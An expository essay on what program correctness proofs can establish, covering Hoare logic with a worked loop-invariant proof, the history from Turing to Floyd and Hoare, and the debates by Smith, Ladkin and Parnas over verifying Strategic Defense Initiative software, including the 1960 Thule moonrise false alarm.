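# The limits of program correctness proofs, from missile defense to AI

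## What a correctness proof is and why missile defense made it matter

A program correctness proof is a mathematical proof that every run of a computer program satisfies a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. Formal verification is the practice of producing such proofs, usually with software that builds or checks them. The idea is nearly as old as the programmable computer, but it remained a fairly specialized subject until the 1980s, when the United States set out to develop a computer-run missile defense that nobody could fully test beforehand. Proof looked like a possible substitute for full testing, so it became important to know what a proof can establish.

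Programmers usually check a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1969) wrote that they tried a reasonably wide variety of cases and, once those succeeded, believed the program would always work. This testing often took more than half the time of a project, and it could cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Even a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n has a different run for every n, and no one can try them all. A proof covers every n at once, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle.

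### Program, specification and model

A programmer writes a program in terms of a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that the program deals with. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives the example of a medical system that administers drugs, whose designers have to model the patient. They might treat the rate at which the body absorbs a drug as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or use a more complicated formula that includes age and sex, but they will leave out details such as the patient's taste in music.

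The specification uses the vocabulary of the same model to describe only what has to happen. In another of Smith's examples, the specification for a milk-delivery system might be to make one delivery at each store while driving the shortest total distance. The program lists the steps for doing this, such as driving four blocks north, turning right, and stopping at the grocery on the corner. Smith defines a correctness proof as a proof that any system that follows the program will meet the specification.

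### The Hoare triple and the loop invariant

Hoare's 1969 paper gave the field its standard way of writing such claims, the Hoare triple:

{P} program {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, the precondition P is a statement about the values of the variables before the program C starts, and the postcondition Q is a statement about their values afterwards. Together, P and Q make up the specification. The triple means that if P is true at the start and C finishes, Q is true at the end. For instance, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left. Hoare put the braces around the program instead, writing P{Q}R with Q as the program. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021), a lecture at the Collège de France, shows Hoare's notation beside today's.

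Hoare's notation came with a handful of rules for deriving triples. The rule for an assignment works backwards from the result. Suppose x must lie between 1 and 10 after the instruction x := x + 1. The rule replaces x with x + 1 in that requirement, so x + 1 must lie between 1 and 10 beforehand, which means x must lie between 0 and 9. Another rule chains instructions together, using the postcondition of one as the precondition of the next.

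Loops are harder to reason about because a loop repeats a block of instructions for as long as some test succeeds, and the person writing the proof usually can't know how many times that will be. The proof therefore relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and is still true after each pass. When the loop stops, the test has just failed and the invariant still holds, however many passes there were, even if there were none. The person writing the proof has to find an invariant that, combined with the failed test, implies the desired result.

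### A proof worked in full

Here is a program that adds the integers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number, zero or more. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, the schoolbook formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. With n = 4 the variable s takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and 4 × 5/2 is indeed 10, but that is a test of a single case. The proof uses this invariant:

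s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n

In other words, before and after each pass s holds the sum of the numbers up to i, and the count has not overshot.

The invariant holds at the start. The first two instructions set i and s to 0, and 0 × 1/2 is 0. The precondition rules out negative numbers, so 0 is at most n.

It survives each pass. Suppose the invariant is true and the test i < n has succeeded, and write k for the value of i at that moment, so that s = k(k + 1)/2. The pass raises i to k + 1. Since k was a whole number less than n, k + 1 is at most n, which takes care of the second half of the invariant. The pass then adds k + 1 to s, and

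k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is exactly i(i + 1)/2 for the new value of i.

The loop stops only when i < n is false, so at that point i is at least n. By the invariant, i is also at most n. So i equals n, and s = i(i + 1)/2 becomes s = n(n + 1)/2, the required result. Without the second half of the invariant, i ≤ n, the proof would not rule out the possibility that i has passed n and s is too large.

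That completes the proof of the triple, but a triple only concerns runs that finish. This program does finish, because n − i is a whole number that starts at n, falls by 1 on each pass and cannot drop below 0, so the loop stops after n passes. Hoare's own worked example shows why this extra step matters. It divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, with no precondition on y. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the theorem that Hoare proved about it is still true. Hoare listed the missing proof of termination among the deficiencies of the rules.

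The summation proof also depends on its assumptions. If n = −3, the program returns 0, although n(n + 1)/2 is 3. The proof still holds because the precondition excludes this case. The proof also assumes that computer addition works like ordinary arithmetic, but real machines have a largest number. One of Hoare's tables describes a toy machine that has only the numbers 0 to 3 and wraps around to 0 when a sum gets too big, so that 3 + 3 = 2. On that machine, the program returns 2 instead of 6 for the sum of 1 to 3. Hoare proposed stating how a machine handles overflow as an explicit axiom, and claiming a proof only for machines that satisfy the axioms it uses.

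### From Turing to Hoare

Finding the invariant took some thought, but checking it took only substitution and a little algebra, which a machine can do. The early history of the subject consists largely of people discovering this division of labor, with at least one discovery made twice.

Alan Turing presented one of the first program proofs on June 24, 1949, in a talk called "Checking a large routine" at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/8*). He began with long addition. Because of the carries, someone who has only the numbers and the grand total must check the whole sum at once. If the column totals are also written down, they can check each column separately. Turing proposed that programmers help their checkers in the same way, by writing down assertions about the states that the machine can reach. His example was a program that computes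 factorials (1 × 2 × … × n) using only addition, and he supplied a steadily shrinking quantity to show that it would stop. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, redid the proof in a modern verification tool. The invariant of the outer loop has the same form as the one above: r lies between 0 and n, and u is the factorial of r.

The conference report printed Turing's talk with several transcription errors, and a corrected version came out only in 1984. By then others had discovered the method independently. John McCarthy, better known as a founder of artificial intelligence research, published work in the early 1960s on proofs about recursive programs (programs that call themselves). McCarthy (1989) later wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that the goal was to do away with testing programs on cases and instead debug a proof until a computer accepted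 it. He adds that people expected from the beginning that these proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand.

Peter Naur published an informal proof technique in 1966, and Floyd (1967) presented the general method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart and worked out, for each kind of instruction, the conditions under which a true proposition before it guarantees a true one after it. The first example was a loop that sums a list of numbers. Floyd also saw that the programmer need only supply propositions at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop. A machine could fill in the others and then try to prove that those conditions held. Leroy describes this as a rediscovery of Turing's idea after 18 years, though Floyd credited earlier ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

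Hoare applied the method to the text of programs instead of flowcharts. He opens the 1969 paper by calling programming an exact science, and he lists a crashed aeroplane and a world war among the possible consequences of a programming error. He also wrote that, given the state of the art, proving programs would be difficult even for very good programmers and might work only for quite simple designs.

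### Why the US military paid for it

A footnote in Floyd's paper credits the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency with supporting the work. But the US military became a steady customer because it needed to keep secrets on shared computers. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace this concern to time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. Different users' programs and data sat in the same main memory, and in a military installation some users were not cleared to see what others were working on.

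A panel under the consultant James Anderson looked into this for the US Air Force in 1972. It found that "tiger teams", groups assigned to get around a system's security controls, had succeeded every time they tried. No existing system could safely hold material that some of its users were not cleared to see, and the panel estimated that the resulting inefficiencies cost $100 million a year. Patching the holes didn't help much, since the next team found new ones. Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned the study, pointed out that a system might survive an attack merely because the attackers lacked skill or imagination. He wanted a mathematical model of security, and a proof that the system implemented it, so that an evaluator would no longer have to think of every possible attack.

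During the 1970s, government agencies gave SRI International, a research institute in California, a series of grants for work on program verification. In 1973 SRI began work on a Provably Secure Operating System, whose formal specification filled 400 pages. Seven years later, the project's own report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because most of the proofs had not been done. In 1978 the Defense Department launched a Computer Security Initiative, and its head, Stephen Walker, made verification the main technology it supported. Smith estimated that the department spent many millions of dollars on program verification in the decade before 1985.

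The department's criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, took their definitive form that year and required a proof for the highest rating. This proof was more modest than the one worked above, because it had to connect the system's specification with a model of security but did not have to cover the code. Proofs about code took too long to produce. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that highly trained specialists, of whom there were probably fewer than 200, could verify 2 to 6 lines per working day.

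### What missile defense asked of software

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His speech led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, which the press and many scientists called Star Wars. According to the master's thesis *Framework for understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' software debates*, several studies had begun to show by 1984 that software would play a major role in how well such a defense worked.

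The battle management software was meant to track the missiles, assign weapons to them and direct the defense as a whole. In July 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* described a plan for separate battle managers for the boost phase, just after launch, for the midcourse phase, and for the terminal phase, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. Each would assess the attack, conduct its part of the battle and pass on its information. The Defense Department had budgeted $99 million for battle management and related analysis in fiscal year 1985.

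David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) just after resigning from SDI's advisory panel on computing. According to the essays, the programs had to warn of an attack and work out where it came from and where it was going. They had to compute the trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, and allot each target to particular sensors and weapons. Then they had to control those weapons in detail and judge whether each attempt to destroy a target had worked.

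Missile defense software would have to work under harsh conditions. Nobody could know for certain before the battle what characteristics the targets would have, or which of the defense's own computers and communication links would still work after an enemy attack. The calculations had fixed deadlines, and the engagement would be so short that people would have little chance to intervene and none to correct the program. Smith described proposed systems in which computers would make launching decisions within seconds. A realistic test was impossible because it would have required a full-scale nuclear attack.

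Smith takes the estimate of the software's size, at least 10 million lines of code, from James Fletcher's Defense Department study, which reported in February 1984. Engineers had already written millions of lines for Safeguard, an earlier American missile defense system. The overview paper *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* describes an effort by thousands of people, who had to design special testing programs and use simulation heavily. Proof was attractive for SDI because it might cover situations that no test or simulation had included.

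But only small programs had been proved correct at the time. Smith put the state of the art in 1985 at programs of up to several hundred lines, and Parnas had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a larger verified program, the Encrypted Packet Interface, with more than 4,000 lines, but a program of 10 million lines would still be about 2,500 times as long. At 2 to 6 lines a day each, 200 specialists working 250 days a year would have needed about 33 to 100 years to verify it, even if a line in a huge program were no harder to verify than a line in a small one.

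If size had been the only obstacle, the argument would have been about money and patience. The critics were asking something else, namely what a finished proof would be worth. Their main disputes, most of which appear in the chronology by Hamilton (2002), in *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing*, ran as follows:

- 1979: Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, the same Perlis whose ideas Floyd had credited, attack program proofs in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published Hoare's paper.
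- 1985: Parnas resigns from the SDI panel on June 28. On the same day a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, for which Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness*, opens in Budapest.
- 1988: The philosopher James Fetzer attacks program proofs in *Communications of the ACM*.
- 1989: McCarthy drafts a reply to the attacks of 1979 and 1988.
- 1991: A dispute over VIPER, a British microprocessor sold as proved correct, leads to a lawsuit.

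## Smith's argument that a proof never reaches the world

Smith argued that a finished proof would mean much less than the phrase "proved correct" suggests. He spoke at the Budapest symposium, part of the fifth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Smith worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and at Stanford. He promised the congress reasons that anyone could understand, and his paper contains almost no mathematics. Launch on warning means firing missiles on a report of an attack, before any warhead has landed. Smith said that even if engineers could prove all the programs for it correct, people could not sleep more easily.

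Smith ran through several things that can go wrong with a computer system before setting them aside. One was size. In December 1984 a Pentagon task force had estimated that the military needed computer systems a billion times as powerful as the research systems of the day, and even the research systems were far too complex to prove correct. Another was human behavior, because nobody can prove much about it. Designers can get around this by specifying how the system responds to whatever its operators do, but Smith thought this pushed them toward proving statements about the machine's insides, such as that it will raise a certain line by 3 volts, when people want to know whether it will launch a missile only if the attack is real.

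He also doubted that "correct" had a settled meaning. Suppose the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defense, and the Defense Department takes a strong defense to mean nuclear weapons. After a few more steps, a technician is writing a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If a correct program is one that does what somebody intended, it isn't clear whose intention counts. Smith saw a more basic problem beneath all of these, which was that people build computer systems out of models.

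### Computer, model and world

Traffic lights are a simple case. Their designers' model of traffic includes how long a vehicle takes to cross the intersection and how much metal it contains, since metal detectors under the street trigger the change of signal. Bicycles often don't contain enough iron to set off the detectors, and Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble when the cross-light turned green with the tractor only halfway across. Both problems can occur even if the program handles the traffic in the model exactly as its designers intended, because the model leaves out bicycles and tractors.

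Smith drew this as a diagram, with the computer on the left, the world on the right and the model in between. Logicians have a precise theory, called model theory, of how a description or program corresponds to a model, and program verification grew out of that tradition. Despite its name, model theory doesn't cover how models correspond to the world. The proof that the summation program returns n(n + 1)/2, for example, concerns the numbers of ordinary arithmetic. If n stands for the number of crates in a warehouse and somebody has miscounted them, the answer will be wrong even though the proof is still valid.

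Smith said that nobody had a theory of the correspondence between model and world, and he offered some reasons. Logicians developed most formal techniques in the first half of the twentieth century to deal with mathematics and physics. In mathematics the problem hardly comes up, because the subject matter more or less consists of models and abstract structures. In physics it does come up, but the formal techniques don't settle whether a given model is adequate. People also disagree about what such a theory would look like, and even about whether it could be formal.

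Smith thought that building better models, with the bicycles and tractors included, could help in particular cases but could not remove the problem, because leaving things out is what makes a model useful. A hospital blueprint shows how the beams connect and omits the arrangement of proteins in the wood. Someone who tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Smith even said that every act of categorizing does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject.

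Computers act on partial descriptions of the world, but their actions affect the world itself, including whatever those descriptions leave out. When a machine injects a drug, the drug acts on the actual patient, with all the characteristics the designers ignored. Smith put this bluntly by saying that we plug computers in. They land real planes and control real missiles, so they aren't purely mathematical objects.

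Acting does give a system feedback. An industrial robot can compute where a wheel is on a conveyor belt, reach for it, and use cameras or force sensors to check whether it was there. But Smith noted that learning this way requires adequate senses, an ability to revise the model, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". A country that launches its missiles in response to a false alarm has no such chance to recover.

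### The factoring program that answers 1 and 14

Even before the world comes into it, a proof can go through for a program that nobody wants. Smith's example is a program that takes a number C and splits it into two factors, with this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

Suppose the program tries one pair of numbers after another and stops when it finds a pair, A and B, whose product is C. The proof is easy, since the program stops only when the specification is true. The programmer types in 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and C every time. The two instructions A := 1 and B := C would do just as well as the search, because Hoare's assignment rule turns the requirement A × B = C into 1 × C = C, which is true for every C.

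The proof contains no error. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to write that down. Smith's repaired specification adds that neither A nor B may equal 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 for 14 still meets the new specification, because neither number is 1 and their product is 14.

Smith's repairs can be extended. Requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 rules out −1 and −14, and also ½ and 28. But then 13 has no acceptable answer, because it is prime. A program that searches forever when given 13 would still satisfy the Hoare triple, which only concerns runs that finish. So the precondition has to exclude primes, and 1 as well. After that, the specification seems to capture what the programmer wanted. The repairs end fairly quickly for factoring because everything that matters is arithmetic.

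Smith concluded from the example that a correctness proof compares two descriptions of the same thing, the specification and the program. When the comparison fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and in practice people adjust both until they agree. The two are also very similar kinds of object. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin rejects most of Smith's argument in his reply, *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), but he shows that the two are even more alike. He points out that a step-by-step recipe can serve as a specification, and that in some programming languages the programmer states only the desired result.

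Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they had proved "relative consistency" and to drop the word "correctness". He wrote that using "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He still thought the proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out the model, and they often find bugs like the 1 and 14 during the attempt.

The new name is accurate but slightly understates what a proof can do. Proving that two descriptions agree is more useful when one is easier to check than the other. Anyone can try n(n + 1)/2 on a few numbers, so it helps to know that a loop always agrees with it. The 400-page specification of the Provably Secure Operating System was much harder to check. Smith thought that real specifications tended to be extremely complex and as prone to bugs as programs.

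### The refrigerator contract

Most specifications concern things harder to define than factors. Smith had heard that General Electric wanted to prove the programs in its washing machines free of bugs, because one serious bug could wipe out the profit on a model. He asked his audience to imagine the company ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract would have to be precise enough that the company would be happy with any refrigerator that met it.

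A first draft might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic meter. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, makes a terrible noise, or flings projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The company could add a clause for each of these, but there are hundreds of such properties, and it would not think of most of them until something went wrong.

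The draft is also too strict. A customer puts a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complains that the temperature has left the permitted range. Others turn the refrigerator upside down, take it into outer space, spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute, or unplug it. The customers are at fault, but the contract has no terms for how the refrigerator may be used. To exclude these complaints, the company would have to describe the refrigerator's environment as well as the refrigerator, and decide which parts of the environment matter.

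People manage with contracts like this all the time because they use common sense to interpret them. No sensible supplier would deliver the plastic bag. Computer programs had no common sense in 1985, so designers could not rely on it.

### The moonrise at Thule

Smith's main example of an inadequate model was a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. By his account, common sense led those at a hastily convened conference to discount the report, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The cause was the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth.

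The official histories confirm the cause. Thomas Ray, the Air Defense Command's historian, writes in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* that the Thule radar had begun initial operation only on October 1. It projected two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon passed through the lower one and then, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. This set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command in Colorado. But the computers predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same explanation in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, and add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, also treated the alarm as false.

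Neither account of the alarm mentions Khrushchev. The story about him goes back at least to Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, which reported that Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge that day, asked an officer where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Both explanations could be true. The missing impact points would have given the staff a technical reason to doubt the alarm, and Khrushchev's whereabouts, which radar could not show, would have given them a political one.

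Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a frantic flap spreading over the continent while bombers stood ready on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9 percent, but notes that some accounts describe calm and others near panic. A former radar technician at Thule, whose memoir appears in Radomes' *BMEWS*, remembers that NORAD shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. That can't be right, because NORAD's operations center was still at Ent Air Force Base in 1960, as Ray records. The official histories are probably closer to the truth, although both come from institutions that had some reason to make the episode sound calm. If they are right, Smith overstated the danger when he credited the conference with preventing a devastating counterattack.

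Smith's conclusion about proof doesn't depend on how close the world came to war. He argued that even if someone had written a formal specification for the warning system and proved the program against it, there was no reason to think they would have considered the moon. According to Ray's history, the Air Force had required in November 1957 that the system reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. This makes Smith's argument more convincing, because the planners had thought about natural causes of false alarms and still left the moon out of the written requirement. A program proved to handle every meteor correctly could still have raised the alarm on October 5.

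However, designers can sometimes guard against a cause they have not foreseen. The technician at Thule recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon's echoes did not fit those of a real threat. If the designers had allowed the highest alarm only when the computers predicted an impact, this alarm would not have occurred, even though nobody had thought of the moon. But such a rule might have delayed a genuine warning, so it isn't obvious that they should have adopted it.

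Smith also mentioned two later false alarms, which he attributed to an operator who mounted a training tape by mistake and to a faulty chip. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects the story about the tape. On November 9, 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's regular warning display, and the head of NORAD later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The chip, which cost 46 cents, was blamed for two alarms in June 1980, when a computer replaced some of the zeros with 2s in messages reporting the number of missiles. These failures occurred inside the warning system, so a better model of the sky would not have prevented them.

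### Simulation, reliability and slower weapons

People usually trust a program because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and they allow for occasional failures. Smith regarded a proof as extra insurance, not a replacement for this experience. SDI would have no such experience unless someone started a nuclear war.

The natural substitute is simulation, which the builders of Safeguard had already relied on heavily. Smith objected that a simulation is a model too. It can show that a program does the wrong thing in the modeled situation, but not that the model is wrong. A simulated Thule radar would have received echoes from the moon only if someone had put the moon into the simulation, and a team that had thought to do that would presumably have dealt with the moon in the program as well. Smith made the same objection to war games and electronic battlefields.

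This seems right for simulations whose designers make up all the inputs, but too sweeping for simulations in general, because engineers can also feed a program recorded measurements. A recording of what the Thule radar received at moonrise would include the moon's echoes even if nobody had thought of them. But engineers would first have to run the radar at Thule to make that recording, and nobody had a recording of a full-scale attack on a missile defense.

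Smith then argued that we expect something rather different of people than of programs. We call people reliable, and reserve "correct" and "incorrect" for their individual actions. A soldier going to war in some earlier age might be told to "obey your commander" and "do your country honor". But a soldier who follows orders so strictly that he murders women and children faces a court-martial. Everyone knows that instructions are incomplete and rest on assumptions that will sometimes fail, so we rely on the soldier's judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

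Smith didn't claim that building judgment and responsibility into a computer was impossible in principle. But he noted that people can be responsible without knowing what responsibility consists of, and he said the artificial intelligence of 1985 was about as far from human reliability as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon. He argued that even a responsible computer built a thousand years later would make mistakes, as responsible people do, because it too would have to reason with partial models.

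For the same reason, Smith did not simply recommend putting people in charge. He thought that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should make us as uneasy as giving a computer the same few seconds, because no one can judge such a situation properly in that time. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

Later evidence probably supports this suggestion better than anything else in the paper. The alarm of November 1979 reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, whose account the National Security Archive quotes, Brzezinski heard first of 250 Soviet missiles and then of 2,200. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned that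 other warning systems showed no launches. Those few minutes gave someone time to check one system's report against evidence from outside it.

### What the argument establishes

Smith's paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no proof can establish that its own model fits the world. The second is stronger. When Smith closes with "there will always be another moon-rise", he means that models will always leave out something that matters.

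The strict claim rests on the fact that a proof derives its conclusion from premises. If the conclusion concerns a radar in Greenland, at least one premise must also concern the world. Hoare proposed stating a machine's treatment of overflow as an explicit axiom. The proof can then cover overflow, but someone still has to find out whether the actual machine satisfies the axiom. Similarly, designers could add a premise about the moon. The proof would then cover the moon as they had described it, but astronomers and radar engineers would have to judge whether they had described it properly.

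Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of programming, famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The software engineer Michael Jackson, whom Smith's paper inspired, concluded from its argument that formal reasoning has the same limit where a computer controls part of the material world. Such reasoning "can demonstrate the presence of error, but never its absence", Jackson wrote in a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes.

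Fetzer (1999), in *The Role Of Models In Computer Science*, finds models in more places than Smith did. He treats the specification as a model of a problem and the program as a model of a possible solution. Both presuppose some way of conceiving the world. Programming languages are models too. A high-level language, the kind most people write in, is a model of a virtual machine, and a low-level language is a model of a physical one. So a model can fail to match reality inside the computer as well as outside it, as happens when the summation program runs on Hoare's toy machine.

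Replying to Smith, Ladkin disputes the idea that every system needs a model. Ladkin distinguishes a facsimile from an abstraction. A facsimile is a separate object that shares some properties with the real one, such as a scale model of an airplane in a wind tunnel or the simplified patient in Smith's drug system. But someone who sees five oranges in a bowl has not built a second bowl. According to the philosopher Penelope Maddy, that person perceives something that is really there. If so, a specification could describe the world directly and be simply true or false.

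Ladkin supports this with an old argument about perception. John Locke, on a common reading, held that we perceive only ideas of objects, not the objects themselves. Bishop Berkeley objected that we could then never tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Ladkin applies the same objection to designers. If they had access only to their models, they could not judge whether a model resembled an airplane or a turnip. They plainly can, so they must have some access to the world, and in at least some cases they could put what they observe directly into the specification.

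Smith didn't think that designers are confined to their models, which is the view Ladkin's argument would refute. Smith's robot finds out about the wheel by reaching for it. The access to the world that Ladkin describes comes from looking, not from proving. A person who sees five oranges and writes "five" has a good reason to believe the premise, and the proof starts from there. So Smith's strict claim stands, and Ladkin more or less grants it when he writes that almost everybody in software engineering accepts that a correctness proof doesn't guarantee that a program does what we intend.

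Ladkin and Smith also don't disagree much about missile defense. Ladkin's examples of systems that people can prove correct are mainly mathematical, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers, and Smith had already said that mathematics was a special case. Ladkin adds some systems whose specifications only rule out certain bad events. He accounts for hardware failure by proving that either the hardware has failed or the program does its job. Human operators can be handled similarly, by proving that if the crew follow the manual, the aircraft behaves as specified. But he finds no similar way to handle a mistaken requirement, and he lists the missile warning system among the cases where people may be unable to determine precisely whether the system does what its users intend.

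Ladkin does weaken the claim that abstraction always does violence to its subject. A statement can leave out details and still be true. If someone says that a jacket is red, it doesn't matter whether they mention the pockets. Similarly, it is true that a missile coming over the horizon reflects radar, whatever else the speaker ignores. The trouble at Thule came from something like the converse, that whatever reflects radar in this way is a missile. That statement covers everything in the sky, so it is false if it overlooks even one other object that reflects radar in the same way. A proof that a warning system never raises a false alarm needs a premise of this sort.

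That explains how an omission can be fatal, but it doesn't show that one always will be. That wouldn't follow from the fact that all models are partial, because most of what a model leaves out is harmless, like the patient's taste in music. We need evidence to tell whether some omission will matter in a given system, and the warning radars provide a little, since they met several surprises soon after they started up. After the moon set off a false alarm, according to Ray, others came from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Then the growing number of satellites and satellite fragments in orbit set off more.

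But the engineers also dealt with these sources of false alarms. They kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, and in July 1961 they installed a modification that kept out echoes from satellites too. To deal with the electrical interference, they changed the system's surroundings, fitting suppression kits to the vehicles and confining the signal generators to screened rooms. Ray writes that the false alarm problem had been resolved by January 1962. Wright is less confident, and points out that some surprises may be so rare that they have not happened yet.

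The stronger claim therefore looks more plausible for some systems than for others, which Smith partly recognized. He borrowed the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas where people can list the relevant objects and relationships fairly well in advance, such as warehouse inventories or flight paths into an airport. He contrasted these with any situation that involves deliberate human action. Missile defense is such a situation, because the attacker has every reason to look for whatever the defenders left out of their model. By contrast, nobody intended the moon to trigger the false alarm at Thule, and the engineers were able to fix their radar afterwards.

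## Parnas's argument that missile defense software had no specification to prove

Parnas agreed with Smith that a proof could not make missile defense software trustworthy, but his reason was that nobody knew enough to write a precise specification for SDI. He did not doubt models in general. He had spent years writing precise specifications for the US Navy and wanted other programmers to write them too. He made his argument about SDI in one of the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation, a discussion of less than a page on whether program verification could make the SDI software reliable.

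### Five objections to a proof

Parnas grants that, because programs and specifications are both mathematical objects, it should be possible in principle to prove that a program meets its specification. He then gives five reasons why such proofs would not make the SDI software reliable.

Parnas begins with the programs that people had proved correct, which were tiny by SDI's standards. Those he had seen also performed easily defined mathematical tasks and avoided side effects, which are changes that one part of a program makes to data that other parts use. Practical programs rely on side effects. His example is a program that models the earth's gravity field. Such a program is larger, its specification is messier, and programmers often write it in a language whose rules are hard to state formally. Parnas had never seen a proof of one. Theorem-proving software did not solve the problem, because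 it could handle only programs several orders of magnitude smaller than SDI's.

Parnas writes that even if size were not a problem, a formal proof would be meaningless because SDI had no specifications to prove anything against. If somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete, and nobody could prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected.

Parnas also doubted that the proofs themselves would be reliable. Even in pure mathematics, many published proofs have contained errors. A proof tends to be reliable when it is small, well polished and carefully read. He expected a proof of even a portion of the SDI software to be large and complex, with no reader except its author.

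Concurrency, in which several processes run at once, is another difficulty. Suppose two processes share a variable x that holds 3, and each has to add 1 to it. If both read the 3 before either writes its result, both write 4, and one of the additions is lost. Each process satisfies the triple {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} when it runs alone, but it doesn't follow that the two together will produce 5. Parnas knew of some proof techniques for processes that share memory, but they were harder to use than those for sequential programs or for processes that only send each other messages.

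Parnas's last objection is that SDI had to keep working after an enemy had destroyed part of it. In 20 years, he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. Ladkin's method is to prove that either the hardware has failed or the program does its job. Such a proof would be little use for SDI, since some of the hardware almost certainly would have failed.

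In another of the essays, Parnas lists the conditions under which he had seen software cope with failures. Engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had capacity to spare, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions. Independence is perhaps the hardest to achieve against an enemy. In *RISKS-1.10*, an issue of an online forum on computer risks (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985), Moore imagines that a hostile power finds a new way to hide its missiles. He calculates that if the trick fools one of 100 defensive platforms and has a 70 percent chance of fooling each of the others, the chance that at least 35 respond correctly is about 15 percent.

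Parnas could not conceive of a convincing proof of even a small portion of the software, and he did not know "what such a proof would mean if I had it".

### What better proof techniques could not supply

The objections about size and shared memory reflect the limits of the tools of 1985. Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct, and Parnas said only that proofs about shared memory were more difficult. The objection about unread proofs applies to human readers, but a proof checker can check a proof that no person would finish.

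The objection about damaged hardware is partly an objection about specifications. Engineers can prove that a system of ten computers survives the loss of any two, but they can rely on that proof only if they have good reason to expect that the system will lose no more than two. In a war, the enemy decides how many to attack, and engineers can't prove what that number will be.

In terms of the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, the difficulty in specifying SDI's software was mostly in P, the assumptions under which the program must work, and more powerful tools would not have removed it. A rough Q is easy to write, for instance that the defense destroys every warhead. But Parnas explains that programmers can't write fire-control software without assumptions about the enemy's weapons. They use these assumptions to choose methods for recognizing targets, decide how often to sample the sensors, and filter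 out noise. The characteristics of SDI's targets were uncertain, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of the battle. The number of targets also determines how much computing the system must do by its deadlines, and Parnas thought that nobody could predict even the worst case with confidence.

### The Navy's flight program

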